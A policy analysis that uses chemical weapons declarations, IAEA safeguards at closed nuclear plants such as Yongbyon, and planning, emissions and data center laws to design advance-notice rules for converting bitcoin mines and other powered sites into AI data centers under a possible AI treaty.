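Article VI confirms that states may make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, but it requires them to declare many of the plants that do so. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains known weapons and weapon ingredients with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains other ingredients and some toxic chemicals that industry doesn't produce in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry may produce in such quantities.

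The largest group by far is "other chemical production facilities", which make a broad range of carbon-based chemicals that need not be on any schedule. The table gives the figures for 2012, from the OPCW's report on that year.

| Type of plant | Declared | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 481 | 169 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 445 | 412 | 29 |
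| Other chemical production facilities | 4,429 | 4,289 | 137 |

These other plants matter for what they could make as well as what they make now. Some have reactors and pipes that can handle many different products, so their operators could reconfigure them fairly quickly. Others would need new equipment to make a nerve agent without poisoning their own workers. The convention bans special equipment for highly toxic or corrosive chemicals at converted plants, which suggests that the drafters saw such equipment as an important part of the difference between these two kinds of plant.

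A working bitcoin mine is in a similar position. It is legal and does nothing that an AI treaty would regulate, but its power connection makes it easier to convert into an AI data center. Under the Convention, governments have been willing to declare thousands of ordinary businesses because those businesses could be converted to weapons production, without treating them as suspects.

The comparison has limits. A flexible chemical plant can use much of its existing equipment to make something else, but a bitcoin mine can reuse only its site, and the refit gives outsiders more time to notice the conversion. A mine that runs on GPUs is more like the chemical plant.

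The convention also treats ordinary plants much more lightly. States report more plants than are open to routine inspection, especially under Schedule 2, where only about a third of the declared plants were above the threshold for inspection. Most plants open to inspection still wait a long time for a visit. By the end of 2012, according to the OPCW, inspectors had visited 1,153 of the 4,289 eligible plants in the "other" category, or 27 percent, in more than 15 years. At 137 visits a year, visiting each of these plants once would take 31 years.

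The OPCW still carried out 137 of these inspections in 2024, using 1,141 inspector-days, or a little over eight per visit. If the number of plants has stayed about the same, visiting all of them every year would take nearly 36,000 inspector-days, ten times what the OPCW used for all its inspections in 2024. Under an AI treaty that listed every large powered site, inspectors would also rarely see most of the sites.

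Declarations are often late or incomplete. In 2011, only 66 percent of the states required to declare their previous year's activities did so on time. In 2012, inspectors had no serious doubts about compliance at the industrial plants they visited, but after 188 of 219 visits they needed more information for the declarations. Most of these problems were probably ordinary paperwork, but they suggest that a list of several thousand sites will contain many errors unless somebody checks it.

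The convention's biggest weakness as a model for advance notice is that states usually report ordinary plants once a year. A plant that changed its activity in January might not appear in a declaration until the following year. Under such a system, a converted mine could run AI chips for months before anyone reported it.

The Convention is stricter about the few plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, such as medical research or testing protective equipment. A state must declare a new plant at least 180 days before it starts operating, and must give the same notice of planned changes to a declared plant. When one member sends Schedule 1 chemicals to another, both must notify the OPCW beforehand. These rules are the closest to advance notice of an AI conversion, because they apply to a legal activity before it begins and cover changes at existing sites. But they applied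 to only 28 facilities in 2012, and the chemicals have few other uses, so the rules have never been tested on an industry the size of AI computing.

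## How are closed-down nuclear facilities kept under safeguards?

Safeguards on a closed nuclear plant have no fixed end date, unlike the ten years of inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention set for converted plants. They continue until international inspectors find that the plant's essential equipment is gone or no longer works, even if the operator has announced that the plant is closed. At North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, seals and partial dismantling gave other governments warning of a restart and slowed it, but couldn't prevent it. The same approach would be weaker at a dormant powered site because the grid connection, which is the hardest equipment to replace, has many legal uses.

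The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check that states aren't using civilian nuclear material or plants to make weapons. Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive agreement covering all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, open only a few plants to inspection. The rules below therefore don't routinely apply to the American reactors that owners are restarting to supply technology companies.

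### From shutdown to decommissioning

IAEA (2022), a safeguards glossary with no legal force, divides a facility's life into six phases: planned, under construction, in operation, shut-down, closed-down, and decommissioned for safeguards purposes.

A shut-down facility has stopped operating but still contains nuclear material and could restart quickly. The term covers a reactor that has stopped for maintenance as well as one that has stopped permanently but still has fuel on site. A closed-down facility has stopped permanently and no longer contains any nuclear material, including waste, but the IAEA has not yet determined that it is decommissioned.

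To make that finding, the IAEA must determine that the operator has removed the essential equipment and structures or made them inoperable, so that the plant "can no longer be used to handle, process or utilize nuclear material". The inspectors know what to look for because, when the IAEA first examines a plant's design, it draws up an essential equipment list of whatever the plant needs to operate.

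States must send the IAEA preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. They must also update the design information whenever they plan a modification that matters for safeguards, including during decommissioning. This second duty applies only to plants that are already nuclear facilities. A factory that has never held nuclear material has no design information to update, and neither would a bitcoin mine under a treaty that listed only AI data centers.

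Closed-down nuclear plants can be in very different conditions. Stern and Moran (2018), in *Safeguards for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Facilities*, distinguish a plant in a "state of preservation", which the operator could bring back into use, from one where workers are already removing equipment. They add that some plants don't go through the stages of decommissioning in order, because dismantling begins in one area while another still holds nuclear material.

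### What inspectors do at each stage

During decommissioning, IAEA inspectors mainly check that all the nuclear material has gone to known locations and that the essential equipment has been removed or is unusable, according to *Application des garanties nucléaires pendant le déclassement* (Wagman, 2023), an article in the agency's own magazine.

At a reactor, inspectors first verify the spent fuel and follow it to storage, usually with extra cameras or other monitoring equipment during the move. The operator then removes the essential equipment, and Wagman explains that the reactor core comes last. Inspectors check each change against the updated design information and also make random inspections. *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities* (2022), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, describes this as a shift from verifying stocks of material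 to verifying the plant's design and whether its equipment still works.

| Stage | Nuclear material on site | Essential equipment | Main work of inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-down | Yes | Usually in place | Verify the material and follow it if it moves |
| Closed-down, preserved | No | In place | Check that nobody is preparing to restart the plant |
| Closed-down, being dismantled | No | Partly removed | Check each removal against the design information |
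| Decommissioned for safeguards purposes | No | Gone or inoperable | No routine visits, but a possible return |

Hogue, Hale and Cooley (2022) confirm in *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle* that a state's obligations under a comprehensive agreement last until the IAEA makes its finding. An owner can't end them by declaring the plant closed, or even by emptying it. Routine inspections and design checks stop after the finding.

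The Additional Protocol, which states accept separately from their safeguards agreements, gives inspectors wider access. It lets them return to a decommissioned plant to confirm its status, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, trace the protocol to events in Iraq in 1991, which led to an intensive review of the safeguards system. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 states had a protocol in force at the end of June 2025, and 47 had a safeguards agreement but no protocol. In those 47, the IAEA would find it harder to recheck a plant after taking it off the inspection schedule.

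### A growing number of closed plants

According to Wagman, more than 200 nuclear facilities had permanently stopped operating by the end of March 2023. Hogue and colleagues also estimate that hundreds of facilities under safeguards are permanently shut down or being dismantled. NTI's *Safeguarding a Nuclear Boom* (2025) reports that the IAEA applied safeguards at 724 facilities in 2023, though these counts may not cover exactly the same facilities.

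A closed plant can need attention for decades. Italy shut down its reactors after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and is only now finishing their decommissioning, according to NTI. The IAEA's funding hasn't kept up with its work. Its regular safeguards budget grew by 12.5 percent between 2019 and 2023, while euro-area prices rose by 17.6 percent.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to safeguard closed plants with less effort. A Brookhaven National Laboratory study, *Enhancing Efficiency of Safeguards at Facilities that are Shutdown or Closed-Down* (2016), notes that any resources saved could go to inspections elsewhere. Hogue and colleagues consider how removing or disabling essential equipment should affect the resources the IAEA devotes to a plant, and how a plant's closure should change the assessment of the state as a whole.

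The IAEA already uses a related method, in which it estimates how long a state would need to complete each possible route to weapons material, including the misuse of declared plants. It classes routes of two years or less as near term, those of two to five years as medium term, and longer ones as long term. The agency checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states.

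Under the same principle, inspectors would visit a closed plant more often if it were preserved and could restart in six months than if it had no core. That seems sensible, but it depends on a good estimate of the restart time and on inspectors being able to return, both of which were problems at Yongbyon.

### Yongbyon's two restarts

The Yongbyon reactor is small, at 5 MW (electric), but it can produce about 6 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, according to Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford University nuclear scientist who visited in February 2008. His account is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). A separate reprocessing plant at the site extracts the plutonium from the spent fuel.

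| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | North Korea freezes the reactor and related plants |
| December 2002 | It demands that the IAEA remove its seals and cameras |
| 2003 | It restarts the reactor and the reprocessing plant |
| July 2007 | It shuts them down again and lets inspectors return |
| Late 2007 | Disablement begins |
| September 2008 | The IAEA removes its seals from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request |
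| April 2009 | Inspectors leave the country |
| April 2013 | North Korea announces a second restart |
| August 2014, at the latest | The reactor has run again |

North Korea ended the first freeze openly, asking the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras from all its nuclear facilities and threatening to act alone if the agency was slow. The agency's Director General replied on December 12, 2002, urging North Korea not to interfere with the seals and cameras and proposing a meeting of technical experts, according to IAEA (2002). North Korea restarted the reactor and the reprocessing plant the next year anyway, and did so rapidly, according to an October 2007 analysis from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

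Neglect during the freeze did more lasting damage than the seals did. Hecker reports that one part of the fuel factory deteriorated so badly between 1994 and 2003 that North Korea abandoned the building. This helps explain why at least one government in the 2007 talks wanted disablement to include a ban on maintenance.

North Korea shut the site down again on July 15, 2007, under a deal with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea that promised it fuel oil and political concessions. The IAEA's board had approved a special monitoring arrangement six days earlier, provided that funding was available. IAEA (2009) lists the European Union, Japan and the United States as the donors.

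### How much delay disablement bought

North Korean workers disabled the facilities under American supervision to make a restart harder, but not impossible. They cut pipes in the reactor's cooling system, took out the wooden interior of the cooling tower and removed furnaces and lathes from the fuel factory. At the reprocessing plant, they disabled the equipment that brought in spent fuel but left the rest alone, partly because the plant still held dangerous waste.

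By mid-February 2008, North Korea counted 10 of its 12 disablement steps as complete. The two unfinished ones were unloading the reactor's fuel and removing the machinery that moves its control rods. Workers had unloaded only 1,440 of about 8,000 fuel rods. North Korea had slowed the work from 80 to 30 rods a day because the promised fuel oil was arriving late.

Hecker estimated that restarting the whole site would take 6 to 12 months at that point. That would rise to 12 to 18 months if North Korea unloaded all the fuel and also sold or disabled its stored fresh fuel. He thought North Korea's leaders had decided to stop making plutonium if the other governments kept their promises, but were keeping the option to restart. The country had stored all the equipment it removed.

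Under the IAEA's 2022 definitions, the reactor was still only shut down. There was fuel on site, and much of the missing equipment could be reinstalled. The disablement steps were not equally important, so counting the completed ones made the work look more advanced than it was.

On September 24, 2008, the IAEA finished removing its seals and surveillance equipment from North Korea's reprocessing plant (IAEA, 2008). The seals on the reactor and fuel factory were still in place that day, but North Korea barred inspectors from the reprocessing plant and said it would bring nuclear material there a week later (Arms Control Today, *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*). Inspectors left the country in April 2009. Photographs in the IAEA's *April 2009* (2009) show them with broken seals they had salvaged.

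When North Korea announced the second restart in 2013, experts disagreed about how long it would take. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, told VOA that the reactor could run again in four to six months. Hecker expected at least six months, according to Daily Maverick, while other experts cited by VOA had predicted up to three years.

The three-year estimate was too long. Satellite analysis quoted in North Korean Economy Watch's *Yongbyon Development Page* describes a pause in the reactor's operation that began in late August 2014, so the reactor must have been running within 17 months of the announcement. This doesn't show whether Heinonen or Hecker was closer, and North Korea may have started repairs before the announcement.

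### What the seals could and could not do

The second shutdown lasted from July 2007 until at least April 2013. At 6 kg a year, the reactor could have produced about 34 kg of plutonium in that time, enough for five or six bombs by Hecker's measure.

Disablement explains only part of this delay. If repairs had started as soon as the inspectors left in April 2009, the site would have been running again by October 2010, even by Hecker's longest estimate. The other two and a half years were probably due to North Korea's choice or to technical problems that outsiders couldn't see.

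The seals and the people checking them provided warning, though a seal can't stop a government that is willing to break it openly. Hecker noted that North Korea couldn't reverse any of the disablement steps without the American and IAEA teams knowing. Both times, it had to demand the removal of seals or expel inspectors, which other governments were almost certain to notice. Seals are a routine part of safeguards, and the IAEA verified 26,000 of them worldwide in 2023.

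After the inspectors left, the IAEA could no longer check inside North Korea's facilities. In a 2022 report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, the agency said it could not confirm their operating status or design. Outside monitoring still provides some information. In March 2026 the United States, Japan and South Korea cited IAEA findings that the reactor was still operating (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *Trilateral Statement delivered by the United States*, 2026). The next month the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, spoke of a "rapid increase" in the reactor's operations (Euronews, 2026). The amount of plutonium is less certain, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the latest reprocessing campaign produced 4 to 6 kg.

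### The essential equipment of a dormant powered site

No existing treaty applies this model to AI, so what follows is an argument by analogy. A dormant powered site most resembles Stern and Moran's preserved plant, because it is idle but the owner could restart it. If a treaty body kept a register of dormant sites, it could easily copy the rule about who decides when a site is removed. An owner's statement that a cryptocurrency mine had closed would not be enough. Inspectors would first have to find that the site could no longer house working AI chips, and they would need a list of essential equipment to do so.

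There are four obvious candidates. The times in the table come from projects described earlier.

| Candidate | Time to replace or restore | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Substation and grid connection | 12 to 18 months or more for major equipment; up to seven years for a new connection in parts of the United States | Mining, smelting, factories, ordinary data centers |
| Power contract | Four months for the regulator's approval at Hawesville | Any large electricity user |
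| Liquid cooling | 12 to 18 months or more for delivery of advanced systems | Other dense computing |
| AI chips | 19 days from the first rack to training at Colossus | Scientific computing, graphics, some cryptocurrencies |

The power contract is the weakest candidate because inspectors can read it but can't disable it, and the owner can sign another. Cooling is more specific to AI, but IREN's air-cooled sites show that tens of thousands of GPUs can run without liquid cooling. Removing a liquid cooling system would limit how closely the owner could pack the chips, but the building could still be used for AI.

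Removing the grid connection would cause the longest delay, so by the nuclear test it should be at the top of the list, but many other businesses need one too. The connection at Hawesville supplied an aluminum smelter for decades before TeraWulf bought the site for AI. If the previous owner had been required to dismantle it before inspectors would take the site off a register, a new smelter or factory couldn't have used it either. Few owners would agree to destroy the most valuable part of their property to prove that they weren't planning to use the site for AI.

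Nuclear inspectors also deal with ordinary equipment. Many factories use lathes like the eight that workers removed at Yongbyon, but those eight were in a plant that made reactor fuel, so there was little doubt about their purpose. A substation beside an empty cryptocurrency mine doesn't indicate what the next user will do.

A dormant site could rarely reach the equivalent of "decommissioned for safeguards purposes" while its power connection still works. The register would keep growing unless sites put to another use could also be removed. For example, a smelter that uses all the power from a connection leaves none for AI chips while it is running. Inspectors could check this with electricity bills and a visit, and nothing would need to be dismantled. The finding would be less permanent than a finding that a nuclear facility has been decommissioned, because the smelter might close.

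Scaling inspections of AI sites to restart time would also require different categories. Most of the conversions described earlier took less than two years from the start of work, so they would count as near term on the IAEA's scale. A useful scale for AI would have to distinguish weeks from months. A finished data center without chips might be running within weeks. Core Scientific plans to fit out an existing building at Denton in about eight months, and the refit at Helios took 13 months. A retired coal plant without data halls would take longer still, especially if it needed a new grid study.

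Parts of Yongbyon decayed when nobody maintained them, and a restarted reactor could make no more plutonium a year than before. By contrast, a dormant industrial site could become more important to an AI treaty the longer it stayed empty, because its owner can maintain the substation cheaply while waiting for a tenant, and newer chips will get more computing from the same number of megawatts.

Comprehensive safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons, but an AI treaty would have to cover the United States and China, which have never accepted nuclear inspections on that scale. Agreeing to inspections of empty industrial sites would be a new political concession for both countries.

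### Why an empty hall proves less than an empty reactor

In some ways, the chips in an AI data center are more like a reactor's fuel than its equipment. They are what the parties to an AI treaty would want to count, and the building can't do the regulated work without them. An inspector who finds a hall with no chips can be sure it isn't running AI that day.

An empty reactor is better evidence that it will stay shut down over the following months. Even at 80 rods a day, unloading all the fuel at Yongbyon would have taken 100 days. The spent rods were highly radioactive and had to go into a cooling pool, so inspectors had time to follow them. New fuel would also have been hard to get, and Hecker estimated that if North Korea sold its fresh fuel, making more would add about a year to a restart.

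Workers can take AI chips out in racks, load them onto ordinary trucks and keep them in a warehouse, without a cooling pool or radiation shielding. Later, they can bring back the same chips or install new ones from a commercial supplier. If the power and cooling were still in place and the work went as fast as it did at Colossus, a hall that was empty during an inspection could be in use for training a model three weeks later.

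The chips may also have left for ordinary business reasons. Under a hosting contract, the tenant often owns the chips and can move them to another landlord's building when the lease ends. The first hall would then be empty, but the same chips could be doing the same work elsewhere. The IAEA avoids this problem with nuclear fuel by checking both that it has left the plant and that it has reached a known location. To do the same for an empty data hall, inspectors would need the chips' serial numbers and their new address.

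## What should count as a notifiable change of use?

An empty hall can be running AI within weeks, so an advance-notice rule has to define when a site's use changes. Existing laws offer several tests, but a bitcoin mine that installs AI chips without new buildings, extra power or a new environmental permit could avoid triggering most of them. A better test for AI is probably a commitment, such as a signed contract or an equipment order, to house a certain amount of computing power. If no such commitment had triggered notice, the arrival of the chips would.

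### Changes of use in English planning law

In England, an owner needs planning permission for "development", which includes building work and a "material change of use". Lee's *Change of use issues* explains that the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 doesn't define a material change, so planners and courts decide each case as a matter of fact and degree, mainly by asking whether the character of the use has changed. In the Sage case of 2021, the High Court rejected a homeowner's argument that he didn't need permission to give fitness training in a garden outbuilding. Buckles' *'Sage' guidance on whether a material change of use requires planning permission* calls the decision "clearly correct", although it surprised some planners.

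The law sorts common uses into classes, and an owner can usually switch between two uses in the same class without permission. Data centers are hard to classify. According to CMS's *Data Centre Consenting in England and Wales*, planners usually treat them either as storage and distribution, known as class B8, or as a use in a class of its own. The B8 label comes from data centers storing data, according to RTPI's *Data centres essential digital infrastructure not just employment use*. Barristers at Francis Taylor Building say no class fits them well. In March 2026, the planning minister told Parliament that the class depends on the individual case, though turning an office into a data center will generally need permission (Pennycook 2026, *Data Centres*).

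Whether an owner has to apply for planning permission can depend on how planners classify the site. If they put both warehouses and data centers in class B8, an owner could switch from one to the other without permission. A bitcoin mine has no obvious class either. If planners treated mining and AI as the same use, an owner could refit the inside of the building without applying, because interior work generally doesn't count as development.

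Outdoor equipment may still need permission as building work. Francis Taylor Building describes plans for a site at Didcot with 38 backup generators for each of two buildings, about 200 MW in all. An air-cooled refit with little backup power would need much less outdoor equipment.

English law deals better with divided sites and gradual growth. Courts identify the "planning unit", which is normally everything one occupier uses, unless parts of it are physically separate and serve unrelated purposes. They also accept that expanding an existing activity can be a material change if it alters the character of the use. These flexible tests work when a local authority can visit the site and a court can settle disagreements. They would be much weaker in a treaty between rivals, because each government could judge its own sites leniently and there might be no court able to overrule it.

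### The zoning dispute at Cayuga

TeraWulf's plan for the retired Cayuga coal plant in Lansing, New York, has led to a lawsuit over how to classify a data center under the town's zoning code. The code lists the permitted uses in each district and bans all others. Data centers aren't on the list, so the company had to argue that its project belonged in an existing category.

TeraWulf (2025) first described the project as a high-performance computing research facility, which would have made it a kind of laboratory. In a second appeal, the company argued that the project was "General Processing", a warehouse, or both. The town's code enforcement officer had rejected all these categories, but in December 2025 the zoning board voted three to two that general processing could include processing data.

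Two local groups, FLX Strong and Cayuga Lake Environmental Action Now, sued in January 2026. Their *Verified Petition* (2026) argues that the board's reading would permit almost any business, since nearly all businesses process something. The groups also accuse the board's chair of prejudging the case. These are one side's allegations, but a judge has let the case proceed, according to 607NewsNow's *Court rules lawsuit against TeraWulf, Lansing ZBA can move forward*.

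According to the petition, TeraWulf would provide power and space but would not manage its tenants' data, so its business differs from what the computers on its site do. A treaty that defined an AI site by its owner's business could therefore miss hosting companies. Defining an AI site by the AI chips it holds would avoid this problem and the argument over old categories.

### Modified plants under the Clean Air Act

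The US Clean Air Act has a different test, based on emissions. In the 1970s, Congress set strict requirements for new plants but largely exempted existing ones until their owners modified them. A modification is a physical change to a plant, or a change in how it operates, that increases its emissions. Owners of existing plants can therefore avoid expensive pollution controls by not making changes that count as modifications.

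Regulations exclude routine maintenance, repair and replacement, and power companies have fought over the meaning of those words for decades. In the late 1980s, Wisconsin Electric planned to replace major parts of its old coal units at Port Washington and called the work routine. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work and disagreed. A federal appeals court upheld the EPA on this point in 1990. The five factors were sensible, but an owner couldn't easily predict how the EPA would weigh them.

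In 2003 the EPA tried to replace this judgment with a cost threshold. Under its new rule, replacing equipment with a functional equivalent would count as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the value of the whole unit and met certain other conditions. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2006 because the Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions. A separate EPA rule treats a plant as new if the replacement parts cost more than half as much as a comparable new plant.

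A cost test would work badly for AI sites because owners can divide a project into cheaper stages, and the most important equipment, the chips, may belong to a tenant. Riot's first refit for AMD produced a working data center but reportedly cost $3.6 million per MW, far less than new construction.

Duke Energy's case was about how to measure an increase in emissions. Between 1988 and 2000, the company replaced or redesigned tube assemblies in its coal units so the units could run for more hours. Duke argued that it had not modified the plants because they emitted no more pollution per hour than before. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that regulators could look at total annual emissions instead. The ruling came up to 19 years after the work, which is far too slow for a rule meant to give advance notice.

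Electricity use would be an equally misleading measure for conversions, because a mine can switch to AI without using more electricity. A rule for AI therefore has to measure an increase in computing power.

The EPA also deals with owners who divide one project into several by counting "substantially related" changes together. Under its 2018 policy, it normally presumes that changes at least three years apart are unrelated. Three years would be too long for AI conversions, because most of those described earlier took less than two.

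### New York's pause on large data centers

New York's moratorium of July 2026 covers new data centers and expansions, but it doesn't clearly cover conversions. Executive Order 62, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on July 14, requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to put certain permit applications on hold until another department completes a statewide environmental review. According to ISOC LIVE's summary of the order, *New York State E.O. 62*, the pause applies to discretionary permits for the "construction or expansion" of a data center, and only if the site uses, or could use, 50 MW or more. The summary doesn't mention conversions or changes of use.

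The order's threshold is 50 MW, although news reports often call this a pause on hyperscale data centers, a term that typically means more than 100 MW, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). *Key Takeaways* also finds no deadline for the review. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, mention a 12-month limit but also call the one-year figure a target, so the pause could last longer.

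The order would delay a converted mine only if the owner needed a discretionary state permit and the project counted as construction or expansion. A refit that needs only local approvals may be exempt, because the order doesn't affect local permits. DEC can also continue processing applications that were complete before July 14. According to Blockspace Podcast, TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus avoided the pause because it already had its permits.

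It is also unclear whether a bitcoin mine is already a "data center" under the order. The definition covers equipment that processes data, which includes mining machines. But it also describes covered sites as providing data storage, cloud computing or content delivery, which a mine doesn't do. A refit could fall outside the order either way. If a mine is already a data center, replacing its machines without adding power may not be an expansion. If it isn't, the owner could still argue that refitting an existing building isn't construction.

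DEC does have a useful way to find data centers whose owners don't call them that. Before it accepts an application as complete, it can require the applicant to state in writing whether the project involves building or operating a data center. Kosek and Lee think this greatly extends the order's reach. Even an owner who needed only an air permit for backup generators would have to answer. Agencies elsewhere could ask a similar question about AI chips, though they would miss owners who don't need a permit.

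An AI treaty should not copy the order's exemption for facilities used primarily for research. AI developers could plausibly describe training a new model as research, and TeraWulf has already called its Cayuga project a research facility.

### The bill New York's legislature passed

In June 2026, before the governor's order, the legislature passed a broader bill. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes the bill's main measure as a one-year pause on state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more. The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on September 2 (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026). The Rockland County Business Journal had predicted a veto.

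The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) defines a data center as a site with a peak demand of at least 1 MW for computing infrastructure, data processing or similar services. This definition probably includes bitcoin mines, so a 100 MW mine would already be a "large data center", and switching to AI would not change its legal category.

The pause also exempts changes to existing permits and projects already under construction. A mine owner with an old air permit could try to modify it instead of applying for a new one. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) points out that the governor's order has no exemption for construction already under way. Its coverage depends on whether DEC had accepted the application as complete.

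The two measures also treat divided sites differently. The bill combines facilities at the same site only if they have common ownership or control, so two independent companies with 15 MW each would both stay below 20 MW. The order treats facilities on the same or adjoining land as one data center (Phillips Lytle, 2026). The order's definition doesn't mention ownership, so it is harder to avoid by creating another company.

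The bill measures growth in two ways. An existing large data center would have to fund community programs if a major expansion added at least 20 MW, which an owner could try to avoid by adding 19 MW at a time. But the bill's wage rules apply to any expansion that leaves the site with at least 5 MW in total, so splitting up the work wouldn't avoid them. An AI rule should likewise use the site's total capacity after an expansion rather than the capacity added.

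Gibraltar, Michigan, has used broader wording than either New York measure. Oladimeji (2026), in *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project*, reports that the city banned the "establishment and use" of data centers in March 2026. A ban on use can cover a refit that involves no construction. A month before the ban, the developer Raeden had applied to build a 100 MW data center on a former steel site. Raeden is now suing the city, arguing that officials adopted the ban to block its application.

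### Large loads and registered mines in Texas

Texas has rules for both large electricity users and bitcoin mines, but a conversion could be covered by neither. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, sets standards for customers that ask for a new or expanded grid connection. It applies when a site's total load would exceed 75 MW, or a lower threshold if regulators choose one. Counting the whole site makes it harder to avoid the rule by expanding in stages. But a mine that keeps its 100 MW connection and replaces its machines isn't asking for a new or expanded connection.

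A 2023 law requires large cryptocurrency mines on the main Texas grid, generally those above 75 MW, to register with the state's Public Utility Commission. The register includes each mine's location, owner and electricity demand, so it could help a treaty body make a list of sites that might convert. But because the duty applies to cryptocurrency mining, a mine that switched entirely to AI would presumably no longer have to register. It could then disappear from the list when it converted, which is when the treaty body would need to know about it.

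On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). State officials had to stop approving connections until the audit was finished (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* compares this halt to New York's pause. Eleven days after the order, the state still hadn't published key details of the audit (Cobler, 2026, *Texas’ data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support*). The order concerns sites that want a connection, so it probably wouldn't cover a mine that is already connected unless the owner asked for more power.

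### Five possible triggers for AI sites

The table compares five events that could create a duty to give notice. The timings come from the conversions described earlier and are not averages.

| Trigger | Notice it would have given | How to check it | Harmless projects it covers | Conversions it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building work | 12 to 14 months for new halls | Satellite images, permits | Warehouses, factories, ordinary data centers | Refits inside existing buildings |
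| Signed hosting contract | From under 6 months to over a year | Company filings, or a copy of the contract | Few, if the contract specifies AI chips | Owners that use their own chips |
| Power or cooling upgrade | About 10 months at Helios | Utility records, satellite images, permits | Factories, ordinary data centers | Air-cooled refits with no added power |
| Delivery of AI chips | 19 days at Colossus | Shipping records, a count on site | Universities, graphics studios | Sites that already have suitable GPUs |
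| AI chips in operation | None | Access to the site or a power meter | Universities, graphics studios | Few, but the notice comes too late |

Building work is easy to see and often starts early. At Childress, it started before IREN had signed its contract with Microsoft. But a change-of-use rule is needed to catch the refits that a construction rule misses. Extending "building work" to cover any alteration would bring in roof repairs and replacement fans, and regulators would soon face the same arguments over routine maintenance that the EPA has faced.

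A signed hosting contract is better evidence of what the site is for. Using it as the trigger would also keep the number of notices manageable, since Bernstein had counted only a little over 20 AI deals by miners by July 2026. The main weakness is that outsiders may not see the contract. Companies could also avoid the trigger by keeping the agreement as an option or an unsigned draft until the work was nearly finished.

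Power upgrades would produce many more false alarms if the duty to notify began with a request to the grid operator. New York had requests for nearly 12 GW of data center load in May 2026, and some of this demand may never materialize, according to the governor's order. An order for cooling or electrical equipment is stronger evidence because it costs money. Owners can also place these orders very early, because major equipment takes so long to arrive. But outsiders usually can't see the orders, and an air-cooled refit might need little new equipment.

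Chip deliveries are much easier to define and count. Inspectors can compare the serial numbers with a supplier's records if the supplier cooperates. But a notice required on delivery would come late, and one required only once the chips were running would give no advance warning.

None of these events is enough by itself. A rule could instead start the duty to notify at whichever happens first, ignoring events unrelated to a substantial number of AI chips. The chemical weapons and nuclear rules already tie some duties to a decision to convert or build. A decision can remain private, but contracts, orders and deliveries leave dated records that inspectors can check later.

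### A draft definition

The following definition is this report's own, not existing law or a published proposal. The first part describes the change, and the second sets its date.

> **Part one.** A site changes use when anyone commits to housing AI chips there that would bring its total computing power to at least that of 1,000 H100s. A site already reported changes use again when anyone commits to raising the last reported total by at least a tenth or 1,000 H100s, whichever is more. This applies whatever the site was used for before, and whether or not the change involves building work. **Part two.** The change of use takes place on the date someone signs a contract to house the chips, orders the chips or other equipment for the site, starts preparing the site for them, or brings them there, whichever comes first. All AI chips on the same or adjoining land count together, whoever owns them.

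The 1,000 figure is a placeholder. Baker and colleagues are concerned about thousands of AI chips running for months, so the threshold should probably be somewhat lower to discourage developers from dividing a project among several sites. At Epoch AI's ratio for Helios, chips equivalent to 1,000 H100s need about 0.8 MW of critical IT load, or 1.25 MW of gross power. That is close to the 1 MW threshold for a data center in New York's bill, but the draft would exclude bitcoin mines and other sites without AI chips. A higher threshold would mean fewer notices from universities and small businesses, but it would miss more sites.

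The rule would need to define "AI chip" by a processor's technical performance. US export controls have restricted chips on this basis since 2022. The list of covered chips would need regular updates, but inspectors wouldn't have to judge how the owner intended to use each one.

A signed contract would count even if it still depended on permits or financing. An option to buy land would not count, so Cipher's Apollo site would not yet need a notice. Some notices would concern projects that never happen, but the owner could withdraw those notices.

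### Hard cases

| Case | New notice? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A 100 MW mine replaces 5% of its machines with GPUs | Yes | The power could run chips equivalent to about 4,000 H100s |
| A 10 MW mine does the same | No | The total would be about 400 H100s |
| A hall is finished but empty | Depends | Yes if the owner prepared it for AI chips; otherwise when someone signs a contract, orders chips or brings them in |
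| Several owners share one site | Yes, if their combined total reaches the threshold | Ownership doesn't matter |
| A site grows in small steps | Yes, at the step that reaches the threshold | The rule counts the total, or all growth since the last report |
| A tenant switches from graphics to AI on the same GPUs | No | The chips already counted when they arrived |
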